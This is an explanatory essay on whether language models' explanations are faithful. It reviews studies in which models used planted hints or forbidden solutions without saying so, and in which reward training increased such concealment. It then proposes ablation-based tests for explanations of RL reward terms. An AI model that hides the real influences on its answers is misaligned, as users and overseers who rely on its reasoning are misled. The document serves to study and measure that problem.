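In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, for instance by making the positions of the correct answers in the worked examples follow a pattern. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but that the chains of thought never mentioned them.

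The models in that study were not trained to reason at length, so newer ones might have done better. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that it is faithful. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where using a hint earned reward, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

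Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 responses. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint, and the lowest was 35.5%.

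These percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. The percentages also depend on which text researchers examine. A keyword count found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, found that the two texts differed on whether the hint was acknowledged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress what they recognise. But a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the gap alone doesn't show that models specifically conceal hints. Either way, a person who reads only the final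 explanation may not learn that the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

A test that counts only omissions has a loophole, because a model that blamed the hint every time would get a perfect score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, close it by also counting false claims of influence. A second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether the hint changed the answer. Its score is

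G = √(share of real influences it detects × share of non-influences it recognises)

Always blaming the hint gives a score of √(1 × 0) = 0. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that improves these judgements, which raised the score by 35 points. When the second model instead had to predict answers to varied related questions, the gain was only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly rewards a model if its explanation mentions a factor exactly when that factor changed its decision.

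### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

Planted hints are an artificial test. A broader one asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

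gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% has a gain of 25%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information about how it decides. But in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

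Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and then found its causes. An investigating model edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collected 30 responses to each version, and measured how often the behaviour occurred. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changed the rate by 15 or less. They used these results to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of the tools helped another model predict which edits would have an effect. One tool's outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

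They also trained models on written explanations of this kind. These models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The two studies disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other, and found no advantage for self-prediction. The tasks differ enough that both results could hold. Any such advantage can't help a language model explain a robot, because the robot is a separate system.

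### When training rewards an unfaithful explanation

Training can encourage unfaithful explanations. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on algebra problems. The prompt included a "math book" with the solution and told the model not to use it. Replacing that solution with an unrelated one lowered accuracy by 18.1 points, so the model had been using it. The share of responses that mentioned the solutions changed by only 1.6 points.

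A second test asked the model to fill in a male or female pronoun for a person with a stated profession, without relying on stereotypes. The researchers measured this reliance by replacing the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

A reward model scores these responses from their text alone. It gives high scores to correct answers and lower ones to responses that disclose use of the forbidden solutions, so the highest score goes to a correct answer based on them that doesn't disclose this. In the pronoun test, Ferreira and colleagues had the model write 16 responses and used the reward model to choose one. Stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while acknowledgements of bias rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

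The algebra result is harder to interpret. The same procedure raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered acknowledgements from 2.7% to 1.7%, but the higher accuracy doesn't show that the chosen responses relied more on the solution. Choosing the best of 16 responses also raises accuracy without the solution in the prompt, and the accuracy gap between prompts with and without the solution narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points.

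Their remedy gives the reward model the result of an intervention. For each response, they run the language model again without the solution or the profession. In one version, if the answer changes at all, they add to the original response a sentence acknowledging the forbidden information, and the reward model scores the longer text. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer was the correct or stereotypical one and the new answer isn't.

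They then trained the language model to prefer the responses that the reward model ranked highest. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations with the larger of two reward models. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the answer is correct or stereotypical only when the forbidden information is present, and the explanation doesn't mention using it.

| Training | Algebra, one response | Algebra, majority of 16 | Pronouns, one response | Pronouns, majority of 16 |
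|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Sentence after any change | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Sentence under the stricter rule | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

In the pronoun test, the added sentence more than reversed the harm from training. In algebra it had little effect, and the less strict version made the results slightly worse. The results are averages over three runs, and several of the algebra differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

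The measure also counts some answers that changed by chance. Before training, 24.8% of algebra responses were right only with the solution and didn't mention it, but accuracy was only 18.1 points higher with the solution than without. The model must therefore have been right only when the solution was missing on at least 6.7% of problems. If answers change for unrelated reasons about as often in each direction, roughly a quarter of the explanations counted as unfaithful may not involve the solution.

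Like the reward model, people who rate explanations of reward terms can reward only what sounds right unless they can see ablation results.

### From a model's own answer to another agent's reward

All of these studies examine why a model gave a particular answer. To explain the delivery robot's reward, a language model has to describe another system, using that system's code and training log. Testing a claim about a reward term also requires training new agents, whereas Karvonen and colleagues could edit a prompt and collect 30 responses in minutes, and a whole investigation cost one or two dollars. The error rates above therefore show that plausible explanations can be wrong, but they don't measure how often a language model misjudges a reward term.

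*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) counted invented claims in 30 language-model explanations of three policies, and found fewer when the language model received a compact description of the agent's behaviour. *RewardExplainer* and *reward-lens* compare explanations with the effects of interventions, but they measure those effects on a reward model's score rather than on the agent trained with it.

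Five searches of arXiv found no study that scores language models' explanations of reward terms against retraining ablations. One may exist elsewhere or under other search terms. *AblationBench* (2025) and *AbGen* (2025) test whether language models can plan suitable ablations, which doesn't require predicting the results. *FARL* (2026), a system that automatically designs rewards and other parts of training, comes closer. It proposes an explanation for a failure and predicts what a change should improve. Before testing the prediction, it specifies which components will change, the seeds and the training budget. It can hold everything else constant to examine one explanation, or change several components at once when the goal is only better performance.

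*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a success rate. Language models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as predicting taxi fares. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing code, the proposal and the edited code. After excluding failed runs and unusable predictions, Bansal and colleagues compared predictions with results for 269 changes.

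| Predictor | Variation explained (R²) | Correct direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

A slope of 1 would mean that the predicted changes were the right size on average. All five models underestimated large changes, and their accuracy varied between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R², for example, was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. Some confident predictions were wrong. Opus 5.5 predicted that stronger regularisation would harm a dog-breed classifier by 1.29 standard deviations, but it helped by 1.00.

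These results suggest that a current model could predict the effects of reward ablations better than chance. They don't measure how much better, because Bansal and colleagues changed small prediction programs, not rewards, and ran each change once. Reinforcement learning may be harder to predict, since removing a reward term also changes the agent's later experience.

### A test for explanations of reward terms

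The designer first chooses the reward, the performance measure, the training budget and how small an effect must be to count as negligible. The question must state the performance measure, because the correct prediction can depend on it.

The explainer then receives the reward code, a description of the task and the log of a normal training run. It predicts how the terms rank by leave-one-out effect and whether removing each one would lower performance, raise it or make no practical difference. The designer stores these predictions before anyone runs an ablation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model's explanations can vary between runs on the same input, so the designer should ask the explainer several times and report the spread of its answers.

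After the ablations, the designer can score the ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Take the ranking by absolute payout on the path:

| Term | Payout | Rank by payout | Leave-one-out effect | Rank by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime bonus | 20 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Delivery | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Time | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
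| Safety | 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 2 |

Tied terms each get the average of their ranks. Subtracting the mean rank of 2.5 from each rank, multiplying the two columns and adding the products gives −1.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 − 0.75 = −1. The two columns' sums of squares are 5 and 4.5, so the correlation is −1/√(5 × 4.5) = −0.21. A designer who decided which terms to keep by how much reward each term gave would do slightly worse than by guessing.

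The designer should check each predicted direction against the measured interval for that term's effect. Suppose an effect within 2 points either way is negligible and the explainer predicts that a term helps. An interval from 3 to 8 supports the prediction, one from −1 to 1.5 contradicts it, and one from −1 to 6 is inconclusive. A predicted ranking of two terms is also inconclusive when the interval for the difference between their effects includes zero. The designer should report such cases separately instead of counting them as errors.

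### Baselines and controls

A language model's ranking is useful only if it beats simpler ones. The obvious baselines are each term's weight, its return share, its influence on the trained agent, and a ranking by a person or model that sees only the terms' names and the performance measure. For the delivery robot, the weights are all equal, so they give no ranking. Influence requires continuous actions, so the table uses differences in expected reward instead.

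| Basis for the ranking | Order | Rank correlation with effects |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute payout on the path | Uptime, delivery, time, safety | −0.21 |
| Difference between path and street | Safety, time, then delivery and uptime tied | −0.06 |
| Difference between path and staying put | Delivery, time, safety, uptime | 0.63 |
| Names alone | Delivery, safety, time, uptime | 0.95 |

The last row assumes that someone who knows the measure is undamaged deliveries would rank delivery first, safety second and uptime last. The names in this example are accurate, so that ranking gets the highest score possible without ties. A language model that got the same score wouldn't have shown that it understood the code or the log. Names are less reliable in real rewards. When Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona removed a term called faithfulness, the F1 score for detecting claims rose by 13 points.

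Renaming the terms directly tests whether an explainer relies on their names. The designer can replace the names with neutral labels, or swap them, while leaving the code that calculates each term unchanged. Swapping "safety" and "uptime" lowers the names-only correlation from 0.95 to 0.32, but it shouldn't affect an explainer that works from the calculations. The designer also has to remove comments from the code, since they may reveal the original names.

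The designer can also check an explainer by adding a decoy term with a weight of zero. For example, a term called "damage prevention" could count undamaged deliveries and multiply the count by zero. Its name sounds important and its unweighted value tracks performance perfectly, but removing it can't change the reward, so the designer knows without an ablation that an explainer crediting it is wrong. The log should show unweighted values for every term, because a row of zeros would reveal the decoy.

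The designer can also replace the log with one from an agent trained on a different reward that has the same terms. If the explainer gives the same ranking with equal confidence, it probably isn't using the log.

One reward isn't enough for these tests, because a random order of the robot's four terms has a 1 in 12 chance of reaching the top score of 0.95. Over 20 different four-term rewards, guessing would usually give an average correlation between −0.25 and 0.25, so a higher average would be good evidence of skill. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting 5-point effects takes 75 training runs per reward, or 1,500 for all 20. Using published ablations would take less compute, but many lack repeated runs, and the results may be in a language model's training data.

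Random variation also limits how well any explainer can do. *LocusRL* (2026), which uses competitive games to test rewards written by language models, found that some effects were specific to particular seeds. Repeating the ablations with new seeds and correlating the two sets of effects would show how much agreement is realistic. The effects also depend on the training setup. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that the choice of algorithm, the data and the way the model generates its answers all confound the impact of a reward. The explainer should therefore know the setup, and its score applies only to similar setups.

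### When a mismatch is not an error

An explanation may differ from an ablation result because it is about a different question. The time term has no leave-one-out effect for the robot, but time did count against the path when the robot compared it with the street. The right way to test that claim is to compare the component values of the two routes.

An explanation can differ from an ablation result and still be correct, but only if it passes the test that fits its claim. Anderson and colleagues' strategy agent had charts that forecast heavy damage to its own side, and those forecasts were wrong about the trained agent's future, whatever an ablation might have shown. An explanation also goes wrong if it moves from a correct claim about a decision to advice about the reward, for instance that the designer can delete the time term because safety decided the robot's choice. This robot happens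 not to need the time term, but comparing the two options doesn't establish that.

Leave-one-out effects can also be the wrong standard for a claim about several terms. For example, testing whether the robot needs at least one of two identical damage penalties requires removing both.

Many explanations are too vague to match to a test. For example, "Safety was a minor factor" is true if it refers to the robot's payout, but false if it refers to its choice between the routes or its performance after retraining. The designer has to ask which meaning the explainer intends before running the ablation, because afterwards it is easy to choose the meaning that fits the result. GPT-4's remark about the posture term in Eureka is clearer because it is about learning, so retraining without the term could check it.
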